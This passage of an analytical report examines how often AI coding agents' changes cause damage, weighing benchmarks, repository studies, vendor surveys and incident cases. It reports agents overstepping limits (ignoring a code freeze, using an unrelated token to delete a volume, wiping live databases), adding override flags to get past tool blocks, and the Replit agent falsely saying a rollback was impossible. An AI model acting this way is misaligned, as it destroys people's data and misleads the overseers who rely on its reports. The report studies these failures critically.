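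Even so, the company data suggest that task length is only part of the problem. Success at OpenAI fell from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks about 15 times as long, while the curve in the table predicts a fall to about 31%. Short tasks therefore fail more often, relative to long ones, than METR's tasks would suggest. Missing information could be one reason, because a request for a five-minute task can omit something important as easily as a request for a long one.

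### Agents that go beyond the task

Unlike a script, which contains a fixed set of commands, an agent decides what to do next as it works. An agent can therefore do harm while reaching a correct answer, for example by deleting files to free up space.

OpenAI tested a related risk, that a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

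The test deliberately put the model in situations likely to lead it to overstep, so the 48% is not a rate for everyday use. Overstepping also does not always destroy anything. The 0% depends on a limited number of trials. Even with no cases in 100 trials, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. OpenAI designed the test with one incident in mind, so a model could do well on it and still cause harm in another way, such as running a destructive command on a system it is allowed to change.

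### Why a benchmark failure rate is not a damage rate

A benchmark gives only a rough measure of errors per change, the first factor in the damage calculation, because a failed task may not produce any harmful code. The model may have stopped early, run out of time or produced a program that would not start. A user would notice these failures and not release the code.

Benchmarks also contain harder tasks than people usually delegate. Researchers replace easy tasks with harder ones because a test that every model passes cannot be used to tell the models apart. A routine command to restart a server should fail much less often than the average benchmark task.

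Other differences make benchmark error rates too low for operational work. Like the laboratory word problems, a benchmark supplies the information needed to reach its known answer, so it leaves out errors like the one in the billing migration. Benchmarks that compare final results also don't measure what happens while the code runs, so a migration that produces the right table would pass even if it would lock a large live table for an hour.

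The harm an error does also depends on where the code runs. In a benchmark, the shop's query that counts some orders twice is one wrong answer. In a monthly sales report, it produces a total that a manager may notice is too high. In a script that charges customers' cards, it double-charges every customer whose order went out in two parcels.

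## What happened to AI-written changes after they were merged

Benchmarks count every wrong answer, including those a developer would have thrown away. Records from real software projects start with changes that somebody accepted and show how many needed repair. Most of this evidence comes from open-source projects on GitHub, where anyone can read the full history. Company records are closer to live systems, but most of the companies that publish them sell software for dealing with the problems they report.

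### How the repository studies work

Researchers first find the merged pull requests that an AI agent wrote. GitHub's Copilot agent and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use the account of the developer who started them, so researchers look for traces such as a branch name beginning with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author. They then follow each merged change for a fixed period, usually 30 or 90 days, and record whether anyone repaired or undid it. They do the same for human-written changes, preferably in the same projects, because projects differ in how carefully they test and how readily they revert.

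Many of these studies use AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that the five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects that have more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Studies of this subset are therefore not independent of each other, and any peculiarity of those months or projects can affect all of them.

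The studies also leave out changes that failed a project's tests or that its maintainers rejected. They measure only the errors left in merged changes, so their figures should be much lower than benchmark failure rates.

### Fixes within 30 days

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged AI-written changes and 5,044 human-written ones in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. For each change, the researchers looked for a later pull request that might have fixed it. This "candidate fix" had to merge into the same project within 30 days, be classified as a fix in AIDev, and edit at least one of the same files, not counting files such as change logs that nearly every pull request touches. Of the 4,505 AI-written changes they could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix.

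Most of the candidate fixes repaired something other than the agent's change. For example, an agent might add a new currency to a shop's payment file, and a week later somebody might correct a rounding error that has been in the same file for years. That correction meets all the conditions for a candidate, even though the agent's change was fine.

Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs of pull requests and judged whether the later one fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 pairs. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the other 4,716 pairs. When one researcher checked a new sample of its answers, 54 of the 60 fixes it had identified were real, and its accuracy was the same for AI-written and human-written changes. Of the 4,505 AI-written changes, 203 (4.5%) had a verified fix, about a fifth of those that had a candidate fix.

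The human data end on 28 June 2025, so the researchers cut both groups off at that date. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 AI-written changes (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human-written ones (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes. Because fixes were rare, the ratio of rates is almost the same. The small number of changes with fixes makes the uncertainty range wide, from 1.10 to 2.39.

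The researchers' search for fixes may have exaggerated the difference. They searched only the pull requests in their two groups, and Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that AIDev contains only a sample of human-written pull requests. The search must therefore have missed some fixes that people wrote. People wrote 89% of the fixes found for human-written changes but only 27% of those found for AI-written changes, so most of the missed fixes were probably for human-written changes.

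Missing fixes could greatly affect this comparison. If the data contained all the fixes agents wrote but only half of those people wrote, the true rates would be roughly 4.7% for AI-written changes and 4.4% for human-written ones. The share of fixes missing is unknown, and the uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39 does not account for them.

Both rates also underestimate how many changes needed fixing, because they leave out repairs that took more than 30 days, repairs in a different file, and repairs included in a pull request with another purpose.

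### Reverts within 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, rather than fixes, over 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

Kraishan detected reverts by finding the file that each pull request had changed most and checking the messages on that file's later commits. (A commit is a saved set of edits, and a pull request contains one or more.) If any message suggested a revert, the pull request counted as reverted. Kraishan did not check which change the commit undid, so if an agent edited a busy file and somebody reverted a colleague's unrelated work in it two months later, the agent's change would count as reverted.

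Kraishan's revert rate for human-written pull requests was 11.5%. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that only 0.9% to 1.6% of human-written commits were reverted, depending on the set of projects. A typical pull request has about two commits, far too few to explain the difference. The two studies covered different projects, but many of Kraishan's reverts probably undid something other than the pull request they were counted against.

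### Why the two studies point in different directions

Combining Kraishan's figures for the five agents gives a revert rate of about 7.7%, well below the human 11.5%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more fixes for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The figures for each agent show that the two measures also rank the agents differently:

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Counted as reverted within 90 days |
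|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% of 2,049 | 6.1% of 17,756 |
| Cursor | 5.2% of 153 | 11.4% of 946 |
| Devin | 3.7% of 1,519 | 14.5% of 2,185 |
| Copilot | 3.5% of 721 | 12.5% of 2,094 |
| Claude Code | 3.2% of 63 | 10.5% of 267 |

Codex wrote about three-quarters of the AI-written changes in Kraishan's revert count, so it largely determines the combined rate. The other four agents together have a revert rate of about 13%, slightly above the human rate. But the mix of agents can't fully explain the disagreement, because Codex has both the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate.

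Part of the reason may be that developers can respond to the same problem with either a fix or a revert. A developer who already has Codex open may find it easier to ask for a correction than to undo the change and start again, which would produce many fixes and few reverts. Codex wrote 59% of the verified fixes to its own changes. This explanation is a guess, since neither study asked developers why they chose one or the other.

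The AI-written and human-written changes also came from partly different projects. Kraishan took human-written changes only from 810 projects that also had AI-written ones, but took AI-written changes from all 2,807. Fewer than a third of the AI-written changes came from those 810 projects. Files that Codex edited had about as many later commits as files that people edited, so a lack of later activity does not explain Codex's low revert rate. Different working habits across projects might explain it, because someone working alone has less reason to make a formal revert than a large team does.

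Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and neither study could assign tasks at random. An agent given mostly small, well-defined tasks will look more reliable than one given difficult ones.

Differences in how busy developers are can also distort a count of fixes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a company that told its engineers to double their output. Engineers there opened a bug fix within a week of their AI-written changes 5.3 percentage points more often than after their other changes. They also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, so nearly all of the apparent excess in fixes could reflect busier engineers. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided most of this problem by checking what each fix repaired.

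The count of verified fixes is better evidence about errors than Kraishan's figures, because somebody checked that each fix belonged with its change. But the count lacks human fixes, so it doesn't show whether AI-written changes were worse. Kraishan's figures are weak evidence that Codex was twice as reliable as people or that Devin was less reliable.

### Other comparisons with human-written changes

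Some agents rarely open pull requests, so studying their work requires data beyond AIDev's pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus searched the commit histories of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025, while AIDev has only 5,137 of its pull requests. In the months that AIDev covers, searching only pull requests would have missed 79% of the repositories in which they found Claude Code's work.

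Claude Code's commits had a revert rate of 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for human-written commits in the same projects. For Aider, an open-source tool, the rate was 0.17%, compared with 0.90% for people. OpenHands, another open-source agent, had a higher rate than people, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%. Developers used all three agents disproportionately for bug fixes, so the agents and people were not doing the same mix of tasks. Revert rates also exclude edits that someone later overwrote without reverting them.

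Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared how often merged AI-written and human-written pull requests introduced bugs. They studied 2,275 of each, all from popular Python projects, using data up to 20 November 2025. The AI-written changes were about as likely as the human-written ones to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They chose the projects from AIDev's list but collected the pull requests themselves, so their data are more recent than AIDev's and only partly overlap with them.

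According to *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026), 11.3% of AI-written pull requests contained a potential breaking change, compared with 21.2% of human-written ones. A breaking change alters something that other code relies on, for example by renaming a function that other programs call. The difference is poor evidence that agents make fewer mistakes, because such changes are often deliberate and people may get more of the work that requires them.

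*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compares open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. The share of commits that fixed bugs rose by 3.6% immediately after adoption, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the number of reported bugs hardly changed.

Apart from the count of verified fixes, most of these comparisons show AI-written changes to be about as reliable as human-written ones, or more so. These results are hard to reconcile with a large disadvantage, such as five times as many errors in merged code. They can't rule out a smaller one, especially since people choose which tasks to give AI.

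These counts are also a poor measure of damage. Many open-source projects are components that other programs use, with no live system of their own. A fix might repair an error that stopped a business for a day, or it might correct a spelling mistake on a button. They also exclude damage that somebody repairs without changing the code.

### What automatic checks find in merged changes

Static analysis programs examine code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble. They can check thousands of changes in the same way, but many of the patterns they flag never do any harm.

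*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used one such program, SonarQube, to check 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents were supposed to fix a bug in a Python project. It compared the code before and after each change to count only new problems. About 16% of the changes introduced at least one. Of the 1,190 new problems, 89% were "code smells", such as repeated text or functions that are hard to follow, which make code harder to maintain but not wrong.

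Only 48 of the problems were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of them in its most severe category. In almost half of the 48, the code gave a function the wrong number of inputs. Python stops with an error when it runs such a line, so the mistake is at least visible then. SonarQube could not have found the mistake in the billing migration, because the command was valid.

The differences between agents mostly disappeared when Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of problems by the size of the change. The study has no human-written changes for comparison.

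Kraishan compared AI-written and human-written pull requests by searching for patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of AI-written pull requests and 4.6% of human-written ones. Claude Code's figure was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times as long as those of the other agents, so there were more lines in which a pattern could appear.

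Many of the problems that agents introduce later disappear from the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used static analysis to compare code before and after AI-written commits in more than 6,000 repositories. It found that 22.7% of the problems introduced were still there in the latest version, according to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Developers may have fixed the rest or just replaced the code that contained them.

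### Changes to servers and networks, and newer agents

Most of the code in these studies is ordinary program code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers infrastructure as code, which is a set of text files describing the servers, networks, databases and access rights a company wants. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and creates or changes those resources to match, so a wrong line can open a network to outsiders or delete a database.

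The dataset contains 349,156 such pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. Agents wrote fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, or 23% of that month's total. In 72% of the AI-written pull requests, only traces in the commits revealed the agent's involvement. Changes without any trace of an agent counted as human-written, so the true AI-written share is probably higher. The typical AI-written change was about four times as long as the typical human-written one.

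Barrak and colleagues used an AI model to classify the changes and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 8.5% of human-written changes might delete or replace something that stores data, compared with 4.5% of AI-written changes submitted by a developer and 1.6% of those where the agent's role was disclosed. These estimates are tentative because the sample used to test the classification contained only three such changes. The risk was concentrated in certain kinds of work. About a quarter of AI-written migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, and 24% of the changes that added to existing infrastructure gave someone or something wider access.

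AI-written and human-written changes were about equally likely to introduce a configuration that could waste resources. In 2,645 matched pairs from the same projects, 10.4% of the AI-written changes and 10.3% of the human-written ones did so. The most common such configuration kept Terraform's record of what it has created on a local disk instead of in shared storage. These configurations can cause problems later, but their frequency is a poor guide to how often changes delete data or stop a service. Barrak and colleagues did not follow the changes after the merge, so their study has no failure rate.

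The older figures are quickly losing their relevance. The counts of verified fixes and of reverts in AIDev come from agents of early and mid-2025, and the newer counts of bugs and reverted commits end in November 2025. METR's 50% time horizon for the best public models is now roughly twelve times GPT-5's, though the two were measured on partly different tasks. Current agents should make fewer errors on the same task, but developers also give them longer tasks, so the error rate per merged change may have fallen much less.

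### How many of the changes a person had reviewed

Duma and colleagues looked for signs of review on the 33,596 AI-written pull requests in AIDev's main subset. They found no recorded review of any kind on 61.4%, reviews only from AI agents on 22.7%, and some human participation on 15.9%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite the 61.4% as the share without recorded human review, but that share is 84% when it includes the pull requests reviewed only by AI agents.

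In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, 29% of the AI-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 74% in the other projects. Many of those other projects may each have only one developer, who starts an agent and merges its work with no colleague to review it.

In projects with both kinds of change, similar shares of AI-written and human-written pull requests had no recorded human review (69.9% and 69.2%). The lack of review means something different for AI-written changes, though, because they may never have been read by a human.

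The 84% is not a reliable count of unread changes. The data don't show whether a developer read an agent's code before opening the pull request, or approved it without commenting. The count also includes pull requests that nobody merged. But a comment does not prove that the commenter read the code. About 28% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, and a bare "looks good to me" counted as a human review.

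The share of these pull requests that counts as reviewed depends on the definition of review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 39.7% had a review or comment from an account other than the author's, but only 24.2% had a formal review. Some of those accounts belonged to AI reviewers.

The data do not show whether reviewed changes failed less often. Across all projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found slightly less review activity on AI-written changes that later needed a fix. Within the same project, however, a change with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Review probably did not cause the errors, since difficult changes need more discussion and more attempts and are also more likely to go wrong.

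### Faros and the 242.7% rise in incidents

Open-source records rarely show whether a change harmed a live system, so company data would be more useful. The most striking figures come from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). Faros sells software that measures how engineering teams use AI and helps managers control it, so it profits when these results worry managers. It analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI tools with the two when the most did.

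Faros reports that incidents per merged pull request rose by 242.7%. An incident is a problem that a company records in its incident management system, and companies differ in what they record. Faros does not give the earlier rate, so the rise could be from 1 to about 3.4 incidents per 10,000 pull requests, or from 1 to about 3.4 per 20.

It is also difficult to reconcile with Faros's other results. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, while the number of pull requests each developer merged rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%:

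1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36

Incidents per pull request could have risen by 242.7% only if the total number of pull requests had fallen by more than half. Faros probably averaged percentage changes over teams, or used different teams for each measure. A team that went from one incident to ten would raise such an average a lot but add only nine incidents to the total. Faros's figure for bugs, a rise of 28.7% per pull request, is close to the lower estimate.

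Even the lower estimate does not measure the effect of AI alone. Most teams adopted the tools over time, so their high-use quarters mostly came after their low-use ones. Anything else that changed in those two years, such as customer growth or better incident detection, would affect the comparison too. Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which favours large changes. The average pull request grew by 51.3%, so some increase in bugs and incidents per pull request would be normal even with the same error rate per line.

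The data mostly cover developers using AI tools, because agents working on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. Faros also found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review by either a person or an AI model. Because developers merged more pull requests overall, the share merged without review may have risen by only about 13%. Faros does not report the starting level.

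Faros presents its results as a challenge to DORA, Google's survey programme. By Faros's account, DORA's 2025 report concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros found instead that strong teams had the same problems as weak ones. It argues that surveys record how productive developers feel, while its own data record what happened. That criticism of surveys is fair, but Faros has a commercial interest in making it because it sells the alternative.

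### Surveys of engineering leaders

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, surveyed technology leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026). Of those surveyed, 78% reported more incidents once AI-written code was in use, although most rated it above human-written code when they reviewed it. The 78% figure doesn't measure how much incidents increased, and the increase may only reflect a larger number of releases.

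In the same survey, 62% of leaders said that their teams confidently release AI-written code without checking it line by line. This figure doesn't measure how much code nobody read. The survey also found that 96% of leaders considered the kind of monitoring New Relic sells to be imperative.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo asked 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. 81% said their company had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. The leaders also said 35% of AI-written code reached live systems before their engineers fully understood it. That figure is probably an estimate, since few leaders can have measured it. Engineers may also have reviewed some of this code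 without fully understanding it.

The 81% is a share of companies, and a company with one minor incident counts the same as a company with fifty serious ones. The failure rate behind it depends on how many AI-written changes each company released, which the survey results do not include. If every company released the same number and each change had the same chance of causing an incident, very different rates would all produce 81%:

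| AI-written changes per company in six months | Chance that one change causes an incident |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.017% |

A large company can release thousands of changes in six months, so the survey's results fit a failure rate far below the 5% to 15% of releases that most professional teams reported to DORA before AI wrote much of their code. They fit a higher rate just as well, because the leaders counted only incidents that somebody had noticed and traced to an AI tool.

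## Reported cases of AI-written changes and commands damaging live systems

Surveys show that many companies link incidents to AI tools, but not how those incidents happened. That detail comes from individual cases, and the people who lost data or the companies that stored it have described some of them at length. In the four clearest cases, an AI agent deleted something people were using.

### Replit, July 2025

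Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run software companies. He spent nine days building an app for SaaStr with Replit, a vibe-coding service whose agent writes programs, tests them and puts them online. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had not realised that Replit used the same database for testing and live data.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had told the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. The freeze relied entirely on these instructions because Replit had no setting to enforce one. Around 18 July 2025, the agent ran commands that deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

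Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked why, the agent answered that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post from the next day saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

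Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company began giving each app separate test and live databases and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they could enforce a code freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is its founder's account of losing the company's database. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent using the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. It found credentials that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. PocketOS rented its volumes from the hosting company Railway.

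The agent needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

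The backups that PocketOS knew about were on the same volume and were lost with it. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this account before the data came back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told Crane on 27 April that the company had recovered it. Railway confirmed this in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and explained that it keeps separate backups for disasters. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested, though PocketOS and its customers still faced three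 days of disruption and manual repair.

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. They agree that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, while a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

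On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same command to delete the wrong volume. In the support request *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one that held the company's live data. The post doesn't mention AI. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed without any sign of a recovery.

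### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

In late July 2026, a developer who was reworking a personal website with Claude Opus 5 had connected the agent directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The most detailed account is a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026).

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, to compare the database's actual structure with the intended one. Prisma does this using a second, disposable database called a shadow database. It erases the shadow database, replays all the earlier migrations in it, and examines the result. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma erased the live database.

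The site lost all 22 database tables, including its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from outdated migrations that omitted two of the tables. The agent noticed the damage a few minutes later, stopped, and told the developer that it was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

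The command that deleted the data is meant for comparing database schemas. To spot the danger before it ran, a reader would have had to know how Prisma treats a shadow database and recognise the address as that of the live database.

People seem to have made this mistake without an agent too. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) told Railway that the same command had emptied a company's live database on 22 May. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi), a customer writes "I ran" the command and describes the loss of a live business's data. Neither had a usable backup, and Railway declined to restore either database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same help as PocketOS, and Railway's staff explained that the company treats a deletion inside a database differently from the deletion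 of a whole volume. Railway keeps snapshots to protect against the loss of a volume. Whether someone gets their data back can therefore depend on which kind of deletion occurred, a distinction that neither they nor the agent had any reason to think about beforehand.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames such losses on tools rather than agents. This argument suits Prisma, for which Madden was writing to promote a new version that no longer needs a shadow database. But the two support requests are some evidence for it, since Prisma had warned about exactly this mistake in its documentation and at least one person made it anyway.

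### 48,000 files in under two minutes, September 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds (*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*). The agent was supposed to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options, and it completed most of the tasks. One of the tasks was to rebuild a testing environment, for which the agent wrote its own clean-up script.

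The testing environment contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated them as ordinary folders. As a result, the deletion extended beyond the testing environment to the project's working files.

It also damaged the project's Git repository so that the file history, which a developer would normally use to restore deleted files, could not be recovered. Many developers who discussed the case on Reddit blamed the lack of a remote backup.

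This script had a fault, though it would have done no harm in a folder without junctions. The commands in the PocketOS and Prisma cases worked as designed, but the agent ran them on the wrong target. Like Honeycomb's migration, both commands might have passed a line-by-line inspection, so error rates per line probably leave out some of the most damaging mistakes agents make.

### What recurs

In all four cases, something meant for testing was connected to something live. Replit had one database for testing and live use, the PocketOS agent guessed that a deletion would affect only the test environment, the third agent treated a live database as disposable, and the clean-up script followed pointers from a test folder to working files. An agent can also reach live data without looking for it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that automatically picked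 up the address and password of a live database because someone had left them in a settings file in its working folder.

The agents also had far more access than their tasks required. A token for managing web addresses should not be able to delete a database, and an agent redesigning web pages seldom needs permission to remove tables. People presumably keep granting broad access because it is convenient, and nothing prompts them to reduce it until a command goes wrong.

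Several victims kept backups where the same command could destroy them. PocketOS's visible backups were on the deleted volume, and the Git history was stored alongside the files it was supposed to protect. *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes another case, in which the operator of DataTalksClub, an online course platform, reported that Claude Code had deleted its database with one Terraform command. Two and a half years of homework and projects disappeared, along with the automated snapshots.

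Finally, nothing forced a pause before an irreversible step. Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's safety rules were written instructions, which a model may fail to follow, and neither the database nor the hosting company's system enforced them. Warnings from the tools may not help much either. Madden notes that when a database tool blocks a destructive command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to complete a task can add that option. Once a deletion has begun, nine or even 103 seconds leave little chance for anyone to intervene.

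Three of the four agents ran on Anthropic's models, but users have reported similar damage from other companies' agents. A user of Google's Antigravity writes in *Critical Bug Report* that the agent wiped a small live database while trying to reset a password. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reports losing files outside the project folder while the agent was moving work to another drive.

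### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon's outages are harder to classify because the company disputes much of what the Financial Times reported about them. The first hit AWS in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with it told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had been assigned to fix a minor bug, according to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*.

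Amazon called the incident "user error, not AI error", according to GeekWire. Someone had configured an access role too broadly, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. It also said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Afterwards, AWS required peer review for access to live systems.

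These two accounts are largely compatible, since the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did and Amazon describes the permission that allowed it. PocketOS also lost its database because a token gave too much access. By Amazon's reasoning that would be user error too, although almost everyone counts it as an AI incident.

The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called this "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about the location.

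In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting about them, which referred to a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several common factors (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026).

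Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. If Amazon's account is accurate, a person made the change, so a study of AI-written code would leave the incident out even though the AI's advice contributed to the damage.

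The note and the statement also cover different periods, since the note referred to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 and Amazon's statement is about outages within one week. AI-assisted changes may have caused several incidents over those months and only one in that week. Amazon has the records that would settle the question but has not published them. It also sells AI coding tools, which gives it a commercial reason to play down their part in the incidents.

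Sources also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement exists (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Even so, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* partly bases its advice to business leaders on it. CNBC, which separately obtained internal Amazon documents, reported a vaguer plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Because the approval rule is still disputed, Amazon is a poor example of a company that responded to AI errors with more review.

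### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

The largest collection of such incidents comes from Cyera, a company that sells security products for data and AI agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on 7,246 public reports dated between September 2023 and May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, research papers, the security press and developers' online discussions. Cyera's researchers used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, select the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They do not report how often they overruled the model.

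This process left 344 verified cases. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. Elsewhere in the same article, the 188 are the cases that directly involved companies' live systems, which is a different criterion. The breakdown by type adds up to neither number:

| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
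| Interrupted services or physical disruption | 30 |
| Silent damage to data or code | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

The total is 218. Some cases may belong to more than one type, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference.

Many of the cases have little to do with AI-written code. The collection includes driverless taxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, a customer-service chatbot whose records were publicly accessible, and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. Other examples each rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. One of those users lost most of the contents of a personal computer's main drive, which is serious but hardly harm to an organisation.

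The summaries also repeat claims that others have contradicted. A month after Railway announced a full recovery, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some of its recent data. They also attributed two outages to AWS, though Amazon says one of them happened in another part of the company. Errors like these affect estimates of how severe the cases were more than they affect the number of cases.

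Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, since more use would produce more incidents even if agents were becoming safer. Journalists and developers may also have reported such incidents more readily once earlier ones had attracted attention.

In a later version of *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera acknowledges that its collection favours public and dramatic incidents. In one of the database tests described earlier, at least 54% of the model's failures produced no error message, whereas silent damage accounts for only 23 (17%) of the 137 cases in which Cyera recorded deletion, disruption, silent damage or financial harm. Wrong queries in a test differ from incidents at companies, but one would expect a gap this wide if most silent damage went unnoticed or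 unreported. Cyera also writes that its recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but it did not test this claim and stands to profit from it.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

Each of these incidents proves that a certain sequence of events is possible. An account of the incident can also show how much was lost, if it was written after the attempts at recovery. Lemkin and Crane both first believed that most of their data was permanently lost, and articles from those first days still give that impression.

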